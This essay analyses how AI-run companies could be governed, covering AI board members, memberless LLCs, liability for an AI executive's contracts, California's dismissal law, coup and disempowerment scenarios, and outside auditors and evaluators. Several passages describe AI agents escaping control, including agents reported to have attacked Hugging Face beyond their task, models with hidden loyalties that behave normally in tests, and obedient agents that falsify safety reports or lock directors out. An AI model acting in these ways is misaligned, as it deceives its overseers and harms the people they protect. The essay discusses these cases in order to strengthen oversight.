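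The monitoring cases give directors a reason to set up a reporting system, but little reason to make it good. Sending complaints from the shops straight to a director, rather than through the AI executive, would protect customers better than the law requires.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers, like directors, have a duty to monitor the parts of the company they are responsible for. If a retailer replaces its head of product safety with an AI system, shareholders lose someone they could sue for ignoring warnings, and the board becomes more exposed to such lawsuits.

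### AI systems with seats and titles

Some companies have announced AI directors anyway. In May 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, claimed to have appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL assessed biotechnology investments using about 50 parameters. Hong Kong law normally requires a director to be a natural person. It makes an exception for some companies but not for software. A managing partner later acknowledged that VITAL was an observer with no vote, and by 2019 the firm had stopped using it.

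Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, lists several later appointments. Aiden Insight is a non-voting observer on the board of International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi. Other systems have executive titles:

- Alicia T is a top manager at the Finnish company Tieto.
- Mika, a humanoid robot, is chief executive of the Polish company Dictador.
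- Tang Yu is chief executive of the Chinese company Fujian NetDragon Websoft.

As an observer, Aiden Insight has no power to approve or block a board decision. The other three systems' titles don't give them a seat on a board or make them legal persons that can owe duties or answer a lawsuit. Romanova reports that no country has legislation for autonomous AI systems in corporate governance and that existing systems operate practically in a legal vacuum. These systems have an effect only because people or other software act on their output.

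An AI system's title doesn't reliably show how much power it has. Luna held no legal office, but it hired staff and spent the shop's money. A board observer such as VITAL could also gain considerable power informally. If the human directors agreed never to invest without the program's endorsement, it would have a veto, but the directors would remain responsible for every vote.

### A company with no members

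The natural-person rules apply to the boards of corporations. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible American form. Its owners, known as members, can settle how to run it in a private contract called an operating agreement, and it doesn't need a board. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that someone could use this flexibility to leave an LLC under an algorithm's direction with no human member:

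1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person and the LLC enter into an operating agreement.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will act as an autonomous system determines.
4. The person withdraws.

If this works, the LLC can own property and make contracts, and an AI system decides what the LLC does. The AI is not itself a legal person, but it controls one that has nobody else in it.

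The fourth step may fail because, under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. It is debatable whether an operating agreement can override that rule. Matthew Scherer analysed the law of New York and other states in 2018 and concluded that the memberless LLC was not viable.

Bayern has a second version that avoids this rule. One person sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both, so each LLC still has a member. Scherer agreed that an AI system could effectively control an LLC this way. Corporate law often blocks such circular ownership, for example by restricting votes on the shares, but LLC law generally does not.

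A judge might still refuse to treat two empty companies as each other's owners, or might order them to dissolve. A creditor could also sue the companies, and a court could seize their bank accounts. An AI system may find more loopholes than Bayern did, but courts could reject those too.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, thought the loophole was a serious danger because such entities would help people evade responsibility, facilitate illegal activity and undermine democratic control, according to Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026). LoPucki wanted lawmakers to stop algorithms from controlling companies without adequate human oversight. Brensing reports that no jurisdiction has passed a law aimed specifically at this.

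Evasion seems the most immediate of LoPucki's worries. A person may withdraw on paper but keep the password and the profits, so that the company only appears to have no owner. Rules that require companies to name the people who ultimately own or control them help somewhat, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the federal requirement.

### When nobody knows who owns the AI

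An AI business might also lose its owner by accident. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails subscribers and collects payments. If the record of who owns it were lost, the newsletter would keep running. Nobody would pay tax on its income, so it could charge less than newsletters whose owners pay tax. Tyler Cowen has described a similar problem with AI agents that create new agents without instructions. He suggests that nobody owns the new agents, and worries that people will renounce ownership to avoid tax.

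Fagan thinks old rules of property can deal with this. If someone can trace an AI system to its originator, it should belong to the originator under a doctrine called accession, or ownership by connection. If nobody can trace it but it runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively, accession should give it to that user. If it runs on a large cloud service, it should go to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, much as unowned property belongs to the first taker. When taking it over costs more than it is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty for doing so.

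These rules work better for assigning an owner than for compensating victims. Suppose Fagan's newsletter earns £20,000 a year and owes £300,000 to a shopkeeper it libelled. Nobody would want to claim the newsletter if they had to take on the debt. If they could claim it without the debt, the newsletter would have an owner and pay tax, but the shopkeeper would get nothing unless the bounty covered her claim.

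Fagan also expects automation to change what managers do. Companies give managers discretion to handle unforeseen events, such as rumours that a supplier mistreats its workers. If machines can compute more of these decisions, managers start to resemble trustees, who protect property on someone else's behalf, and the rules on business judgment matter less. Fagan acknowledges that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion.

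### An AI-run company inside a human one

Brensing proposes a structure of two companies to give AI systems a legal role while keeping people answerable for them. An AI system acts through an operating company, which may pursue only a stated purpose. People control a holding company above it, which takes ultimate liability and can undo the arrangement. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

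Brensing argues that present law attributes an AI system's actions to its developers, operators or owners, which works only while they have real control, and that their responsibility becomes a formality as that control fades. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow call such cases responsibility gaps. Brensing's examples include self-driving car accidents and the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody had intended. He argues that legal personhood can fill these gaps without anyone deciding whether an AI system is conscious, because corporations are legal persons without being conscious.

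How well the proposal protects victims depends on how much money the companies have. The owner of a limited company normally isn't liable for its debts. Suppose the operating company has €50,000 and its AI system causes €2 million of damage. If the holding company has formally guaranteed those debts and has €3 million, the victims get paid. Without a guarantee, they might get only €50,000. Even a guarantee is limited by what the holding company can pay, because its human owners normally aren't liable either. Requiring insurance would protect victims better than the two-tier structure alone.

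A similar worry came up in Europe in 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for damage they caused. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, objected that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if the liability moved to their robots. Brensing's human holding company would meet this objection only if it really had to pay for the damage.

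### Who pays for a bad contract

Suppose the toy retailer hires a software firm to configure and operate its AI executive, which runs on another company's model. The AI executive signs a £2 million contract for magnetic building sets, with no right to cancel. It had received the supplier's own test report, which showed that the magnets come loose. The shops sell 3,000 sets before a child swallows two magnets and needs surgery. Recalling the sets and compensating her family costs another £400,000. The retailer, its directors, the software firm as deployer, and the model's developer might each bear some of the £2.4 million. The details depend on the country, but the general pattern is fairly predictable.

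The retailer would be the first to face a claim. It gave the AI executive the means to sign contracts, so the supplier will argue that the signature was the retailer's own. American electronic-transactions law, for instance, allows automated systems to form a contract even if nobody reviewed it. The retailer has a good defence if the supplier knew that anything over £50,000 needed a director's approval, but a much weaker one if the limit existed only in an internal document. The retailer might also have a claim against the supplier for defective goods. The child's family would have an obvious reason to pursue the retailer, as the seller, along with the toy's manufacturer.

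The retailer couldn't shift the blame to its AI executive. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

The directors did not sign the contract, so the supplier would normally have no claim against them. The company or its shareholders might still argue that the directors neglected their duties. The directors would have a strong defence if they had set spending limits, asked for safety reports and followed them up, but they could be found liable if they had received several warnings about magnets and done nothing.

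The software firm, as the deployer, may have given the AI executive careless instructions or failed to connect it to the safety database. The retailer could sue for breach of contract, but software suppliers often cap their liability. If the cap is a year's fees of £150,000, the retailer still bears £2.25 million. A retailer that ran the system itself would be the deployer, so it would have nobody to sue at this step.

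The developer is further removed from the harm and would probably cite its terms of service and the instructions that others had written. An EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so a person injured by a product put on the market after 9 December 2026 can claim without proving negligence. But the family would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and it would be much easier to prove that the magnets were defective. The directive doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses, such as the £2 million.

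Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the "many hands" problem that arises when several organisations build and deploy an AI agent. Each may lack information that another has. In this example, the developer knows how often the model overlooks a warning in a long document, the software firm knows what it told the model to look for, and the retailer knows that toddlers play with its toys. Having to pay gives the retailer a reason to demand the information it lacks before signing with the software firm, though it doesn't provide the information the retailer would have needed to prevent the accident.

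Talk of responsibility gaps therefore overstates the uncertainty about who pays, at least while the company is solvent. Personal blame is harder to assign, since there may be nobody who both knew about the contract and could have stopped it.

### A director in name only

A natural-person rule guarantees that a company has a human director, but not that the director controls anything. Suppose a professional director sits on the boards of 60 AI-run companies. If she works 1,800 hours a year, she has 30 hours for each company, or about seven minutes per working day. A company like the toy retailer makes 5,000 decisions a day. An identity check confirms who she is, but it doesn't show whether she can read the AI executive's logs or would know what to do if she found a problem.

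A human director may also lack the power to refuse what the AI executive proposes. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. If she keeps blocking profitable deals, they can replace her with someone more willing to approve them. So she has to choose between losing her fee and signing deals she hasn't understood, for which she may be blamed if they go wrong.

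Heavier penalties might not help, because they could drive away the people most likely to ask questions. If a director faces a 5% chance each year of a £500,000 judgment, the expected cost is £25,000 a year, and a careful person won't take the job for £10,000. Someone with no savings might take it, because a court couldn't collect much from them.

A human director is still useful, partly because a court can summon her, ban her from running companies and, for some offences, send her to prison. Knowing this, she might refuse to be named as a director of a business whose records she isn't allowed to see. But blame can improve her behaviour only if she has enough time, information and authority to change what the company does.

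The company could narrow the gap by expecting less of her and making sure she can do it. In line with Fagan's comparison with a trustee, it could give her a few protective jobs, such as keeping the insurance in force, receiving safety complaints directly and holding the power to switch off the AI executive. Seven minutes a day might usually be enough for these jobs.

Another option is to let specialist companies, called board service providers, act as a company's whole board. The law professor Todd Henderson proposed this with a co-author, who wrote the Oxford Law Blogs post. Such a firm could employ safety experts and would have more assets and reputation to lose than one person. It could also use AI for most of its work, so regulators would have to check whether its people were really supervising anyone.

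### Decisions that need a person

Some laws require human involvement in particular decisions, whoever runs the company. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Except for some uses of biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to confirm each decision before it takes effect.

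Whether Article 14 applies depends on what the AI is for. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. If the toy retailer opened a shop in Dublin, an AI agent that ordered robot dogs probably wouldn't be high-risk, but one that decided whom to promote or dismiss there probably would be, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment.

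Those duties are not yet in force. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to work largely without people. Their objection is convincing for an AI agent that takes thousands of small steps, because a person who can stop it may not know when to. It is weaker for a dismissal, which happens rarely and leaves time for someone to read the file.

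California has a more specific rule for dismissals. SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system and name someone to contact. If the employee asks, the employer must describe the data used.

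*California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, in the National Law Review, gives the example of an AI system that flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer opens the file and finds that the employee was on legally protected leave. The employer then can't use the AI's output as a reason to dismiss them. Such checks take little time. If a large company's AI system recommended 200 dismissals a year and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 67 hours a year.

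The review's value depends on what the reviewer looks at. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the reviewer must provide separate evidence. The first National Law Review article describes a looser test, in which the reviewer may use either the information behind the AI's output or other material, such as personnel records and interviews. If the looser reading is right, a reviewer could confirm a dismissal using the same faulty time records as the AI. An employer that wanted a real check would ask for other evidence, such as the employee's own account. Andon Labs' staff, who reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker, had at least talked to Luna about facts that weren't in its file.

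Reports also differ on when the law takes effect. The second National Law Review article gives 1 January 2027, the usual date for new Californian laws. The other article and TechRadar both give 1 July 2027, which is probably right because a bill can set its own date.

On the same day, Newsom signed other bills that reserve professional work for people. One bars lawyers from delegating core tasks, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Another stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

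The dismissal law, SB 947, covers much less than an earlier version that Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, and to contractors as well as employees. Newsom objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, according to HR Dive. The narrower law requires a person to corroborate an AI manager's decision to dismiss a shop assistant, but not its decision to hire or promote one.

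## Who controls a company that no longer needs human staff

California's dismissal law protects employees from their managers, but employees also restrain their managers, who can do little without them. A company staffed by AI agents would lose that restraint. The agents might escape their owners' control and pursue something the owners never wanted, or they might carry out orders that human employees would refuse. An off switch in the owner's hands protects against the first danger but not the second, because an owner who gives criminal orders has no reason to use it.

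### How employees limit the people above them

Suppose the toy retailer has a human chief executive, and she learns that the magnets in a popular building set come loose. She orders her staff to replace the supplier's test report with one that shows no fault and to keep selling the set. An employee could refuse, resign, report her to a regulator or leak the original report to a newspaper.

The more people she needs, the harder the secret is to keep. If the cover-up takes 20 employees and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If it takes only two employees and some AI agents that always obey, the chance falls to 19%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but in reality fear can keep all 20 quiet, and one refusal can encourage others. Copies of one AI model are probably even less independent.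 If every copy reacts to the order the same way, 20 copies are no more likely to stop her than one.

Employees can force a board to reverse a decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Whether the staff rescued the company or defeated its oversight depends on whether the dismissal was justified. If AI agents had done all the work, the outcome might have depended on whose instructions they followed.

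Staff at AI companies tried a gentler form of pressure in July 2026 with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatures. SmarterX, an AI education company, quotes the statement's one request, which was for an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

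It is hard to tell how much the statement achieved. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, so it had support from senior leaders as well as staff. OpenAI also endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, so he already had a reason to take the idea seriously.

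In another letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees came closer to refusing an order. They urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

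Companies pay attention to such letters partly because the people who sign them are hard to replace. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research instead of about a quarter of it, a threat by staff to resign would have much less effect.

Employers can also punish staff who speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote publicly that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. His claim is unproven, but he could still make it after losing his job. A company that replaces an AI agent can stop running it, which leaves the agent no way to speak publicly.

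### AI agents that obey only one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what happens when leaders, mainly of governments and armies, no longer need anyone's cooperation. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could do the same work without refusing, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems would have a further advantage over everyone else.

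A chief executive could be the only person who writes the instructions for every AI agent in a company. She could have one agent rewrite the magnet report, another remove complaints from the monthly safety summary, and a third prepare a reassuring talk for the board. If the directors found out and dismissed her, agents that still followed her instructions might lock the directors out of the payment system. The board could make this harder by requiring two people to approve any change to the instructions and by holding the master passwords itself.

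Davidson and colleagues also warn of hidden loyalties. Someone at a developer might train a model to secretly serve that person's interests while behaving normally in tests. If the model then helped train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. Suppose the toy retailer spends £200 million a year on stock, and its AI buyer secretly shifts 1% of that to a favoured supplier. The supplier gains £2 million in sales, and each order looks reasonable on its own. The retailer would think its AI buyer was out of control, when it was actually obeying the person who planted the loyalty.

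A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power also makes it easier for a misaligned AI system to take power for itself, because they have to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. Similarly, a chief executive who gets rid of everyone who might refuse her orders also gets rid of everyone who might warn her that the AI agents were falsifying their reports to her.

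This argument is about what could happen. It is most convincing where one person can secretly change every AI agent's instructions, and a company can check today whether anyone can do that in its own systems.

### How competition could remove people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody sets out to take it, as somebody does in *AI-Enabled Coups*. The paper's reason is that companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems did the work, much of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

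Applied to companies, the argument has roughly four steps:

1. AI systems become better and faster than people at decisions such as investing, managing stock and choosing suppliers.
2. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that give it up.
3. Companies and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so fewer people can judge what the AI systems do.
4. Owners keep their shares and votes but no longer understand the business well enough to steer it.

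Suppose two toy retailers both notice a craze for robot dogs. One waits three days for its directors to approve an order. The other lets its AI executive order immediately and gets the last 40,000 in the warehouse. The slower retailer can cut its approval time to a day, then an hour, then nothing. By then it has stopped training purchasing staff, so its directors couldn't get much useful advice about the order even if they took a week.

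Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay well off, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

The earlier steps are easier to support than the later ones. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output rose, which broadly fits the second step. But managers still set the targets and could have restored the reviews. The study therefore shows people giving up control of small decisions, which falls far short of owners losing the ability to direct the company.

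### What a company gains by dropping a review

Competition matters most when a company saves money by exposing other people to harm. Suppose a small toy importer pays £50,000 a year for people to review its AI system's safety decisions. Without the review, there is a 1% chance each year that a defective toy will cause £8 million of harm. The review therefore prevents an expected £80,000 of harm a year, a net benefit to society of £30,000.

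But the importer is worth only £3 million, so it can't pay more than that in compensation, and its own expected loss is £30,000 a year. Dropping the review therefore gains it £20,000 on average and leaves injured children and their families to bear an expected £50,000 of harm.

Tougher liability law alone wouldn't change this decision, because the importer still couldn't pay more than £3 million. It will keep the review only if it bears more than 50/80, or 62.5%, of the harm. The law could require it to buy insurance that covers the full £8 million, or make the review compulsory and fine companies that skip it. If inspectors catch 10% of offenders each year, the fine has to be more than £200,000.

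| Rule | Yearly cost with the review | Expected yearly cost without it | The importer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability up to what the importer owns | £50,000 | £30,000 | Drop the review |
| Compulsory insurance for the full harm, priced at the expected loss | £50,000 | £80,000 | Keep it |
| Compulsory review, with a 10% chance of a £300,000 fine | £50,000 | £60,000 | Keep it |

Competition makes the first case worse. A rival that drops the review saves £50,000 a year and has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident. By then it has saved £500,000, which it can use to cut prices. An importer whose owners want to keep the review may lose customers to that rival, unless the law requires every importer to keep one.

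A compulsory human review can also stop being worth its cost. Suppose an AI check costs £5,000 a year and prevents £70,000 of expected harm. Its net benefit is £65,000, compared with £30,000 for the human review. Keeping the human review as well would cost another £50,000 and prevent at most another £10,000 of harm. A regulator that can measure results would do better to set a limit on unsafe toys and let companies choose how to meet it.

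The importer's owners don't want the accident, but in the toy retailer's cover-up, the chief executive profits from selling toys she knows are dangerous. An internal review won't help if it reports only to her. Liability can still help if someone outside the company finds out.

### Can owners and governments keep control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* has drawn several replies. One, a set of rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they will still own capital. Competition may give an owner a reason to stop checking her AI system's decisions, but no obvious reason to let it keep the money. She can tell it to earn as much as possible without consulting her and still own whatever it earns. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages and give the money to people.

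Owners could also instruct AI systems to protect their interests. The toy retailer's directors could let their AI executive order robot dogs without asking, but tell it to get a vote before doing anything that would make the AI harder to replace. Such decisions are rare, so the rule would hardly slow the company down. This is a good answer to the story of the slower retailer, in which directors had to either check everything or give up control.

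An instruction to an AI executive works only if the executive follows it, which is doubtful if AI agents can escape their owners' control. If the executive does follow it, the other danger, concentrated power, becomes more serious because the owners benefit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and expects economic power to become concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. It guesses that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved technical alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The distinction between everyone losing power and power becoming concentrated is useful because most people could be disempowered while the owners of AI companies were in full control.

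Ownership doesn't guarantee control. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant said they had very little sense of what their stocks were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. Another agreed, but said there was no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do in practice. The gap is small partly because managers worry about their reputations, employees talk and auditors ask questions, but AI could weaken some of these checks.

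Regulation is the other main reply. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that governments can regulate companies, and that few companies lead in AI. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all, and the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked their government to prepare for something like that. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing the rules. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of America's Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

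People may also object long before they lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. That assumption isn't safe, because OpenAI interrupted its own work twice in 2026. But those interruptions followed alarming security incidents, and a slow loss of control might never produce such an incident.

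### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

AI agents that refuse illegal orders could replace some of the resistance a company loses when it no longer needs human staff. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order otherwise. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of legal persons. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

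A law-following AI agent would refuse to replace the magnet report. In principle, the same design protects against AI agents that escape, since breaking into another company's computers is normally illegal whether or not anyone ordered it. But the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, so knowing a rule doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for legal precedents for duties without personhood and examines the technical constraints on aligning AI with the law. A model that appears to comply only during testing would do little to prevent a cover-up.

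Refusal also has limits when the model is sincere:

- Some harmful orders are legal. The retailer may be allowed to close the repair service that its founder promised to run for life.
- The chief executive could split up the job. One AI agent drafts a blank test report, another fills in figures she supplies, and a third files it. None of them may know enough to object.
- She could replace an AI agent that refuses. Finding 20 new employees takes months, and the old ones can talk to a journalist, but she might install a more obedient model in an afternoon.

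The most serious of these problems is that the owner can replace an AI agent that refuses an illegal order. An agent that accepts correction shouldn't resist being replaced, so its refusal delays the owner only until she finds a model that will comply. Law-following AI therefore needs either a rule that binds every developer or someone other than the owner to check which model the company runs and what instructions it has.

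It might help to let AI agents report illegal orders as well as refuse them. But if the toy retailer's agents wrongly suspected a crime in only 0.1% of their 5,000 daily decisions, they would send the authorities five false reports a day. It would be better to send the reports first to an independent director, who could discard the obvious mistakes.

### Auditors, evaluators and board committees

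People outside the company, or at least outside its management, could take over some of the reporting that employees do now. In 2026, AI developers and governments announced several such arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Who enforces it | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Nobody formally | Auditor by 31 December 2026; committee meeting by 31 January 2027 |
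| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of large AI developers | The state's Attorney General | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Anthropic's pledge | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Anthropic | METR's access had started by 15 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's pledge | The same kind of access | OpenAI | First four agreements signed on 16 November 2026 |

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also specifies no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own.

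The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed some deadlines, according to Reuters in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to hire the outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might face a complaint about deceptive practices. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies, and a new government group called the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. The group's report is due around the start of February 2027, based on Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

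The accord is mostly about AI that escapes control. It commits companies to making sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. On a literal reading, this would not cover a model that broke into a rival's computers on the chief executive's orders, because she intended it to. The independent board committee could help if someone told it about the order, but a chief executive who holds 60% of the votes can usually replace the directors.

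Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits a legal duty. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audit duty applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). A redacted version of the full report goes to the public, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The Attorney General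 enforces the law (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*).

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls ensure compliance. Much of the Act requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get a good audit, though critics could read the published framework and see how weak it was.

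SB 315 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems, update those who use it each month on their report, and send officers and directors a summary every quarter (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). These rules strengthen the check that employees already provide, but a developer that replaced its researchers with AI systems would have few people left to use the channel.

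Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, come closest to replacing those people. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. The attack supports the paper's conclusion, though Apollo has an interest in it because it evaluates AI models itself.

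It is less clear how independent such evaluators are. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred researchers and practitioners, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, seems to fail the last condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group.

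METR is a more convincing choice because it is a nonprofit with a record of publishing critical findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

The main dispute has been over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential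 information but does not seek approval of the whole text, and that evaluators may disclose any major redactions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report could help a rival or a hacker. But a company could also use secrecy to remove the most embarrassing finding, so readers need at least to know how much is missing and why.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement does not give them the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling the accord, which sets a lower standard than that promise. Since OpenAI calls this a first phase, the evaluators may get more access later.

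Even with full access, an evaluator can only report on a project, whereas employees can delay it by refusing to work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The principles also concentrate on AI systems that secretly work against their developers, so an evaluator who looks only for that could miss a chief executive's illegal instructions to a model that obeys them.

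None of these arrangements covers the toy retailer, which uses AI but doesn't develop it. An audit of the developer might show that the model is generally safe, but not what the retailer's own chief executive has told it to do. The board could have an outside auditor log every instruction to the AI executive and every action it takes, in a record that neither the AI nor the chief executive can edit. The auditor could then find the order to replace the magnet report, as well as any replacement that nobody had ordered. The auditor would need the right to report either one directly to the independent directors, and to a regulator if the directors did nothing.
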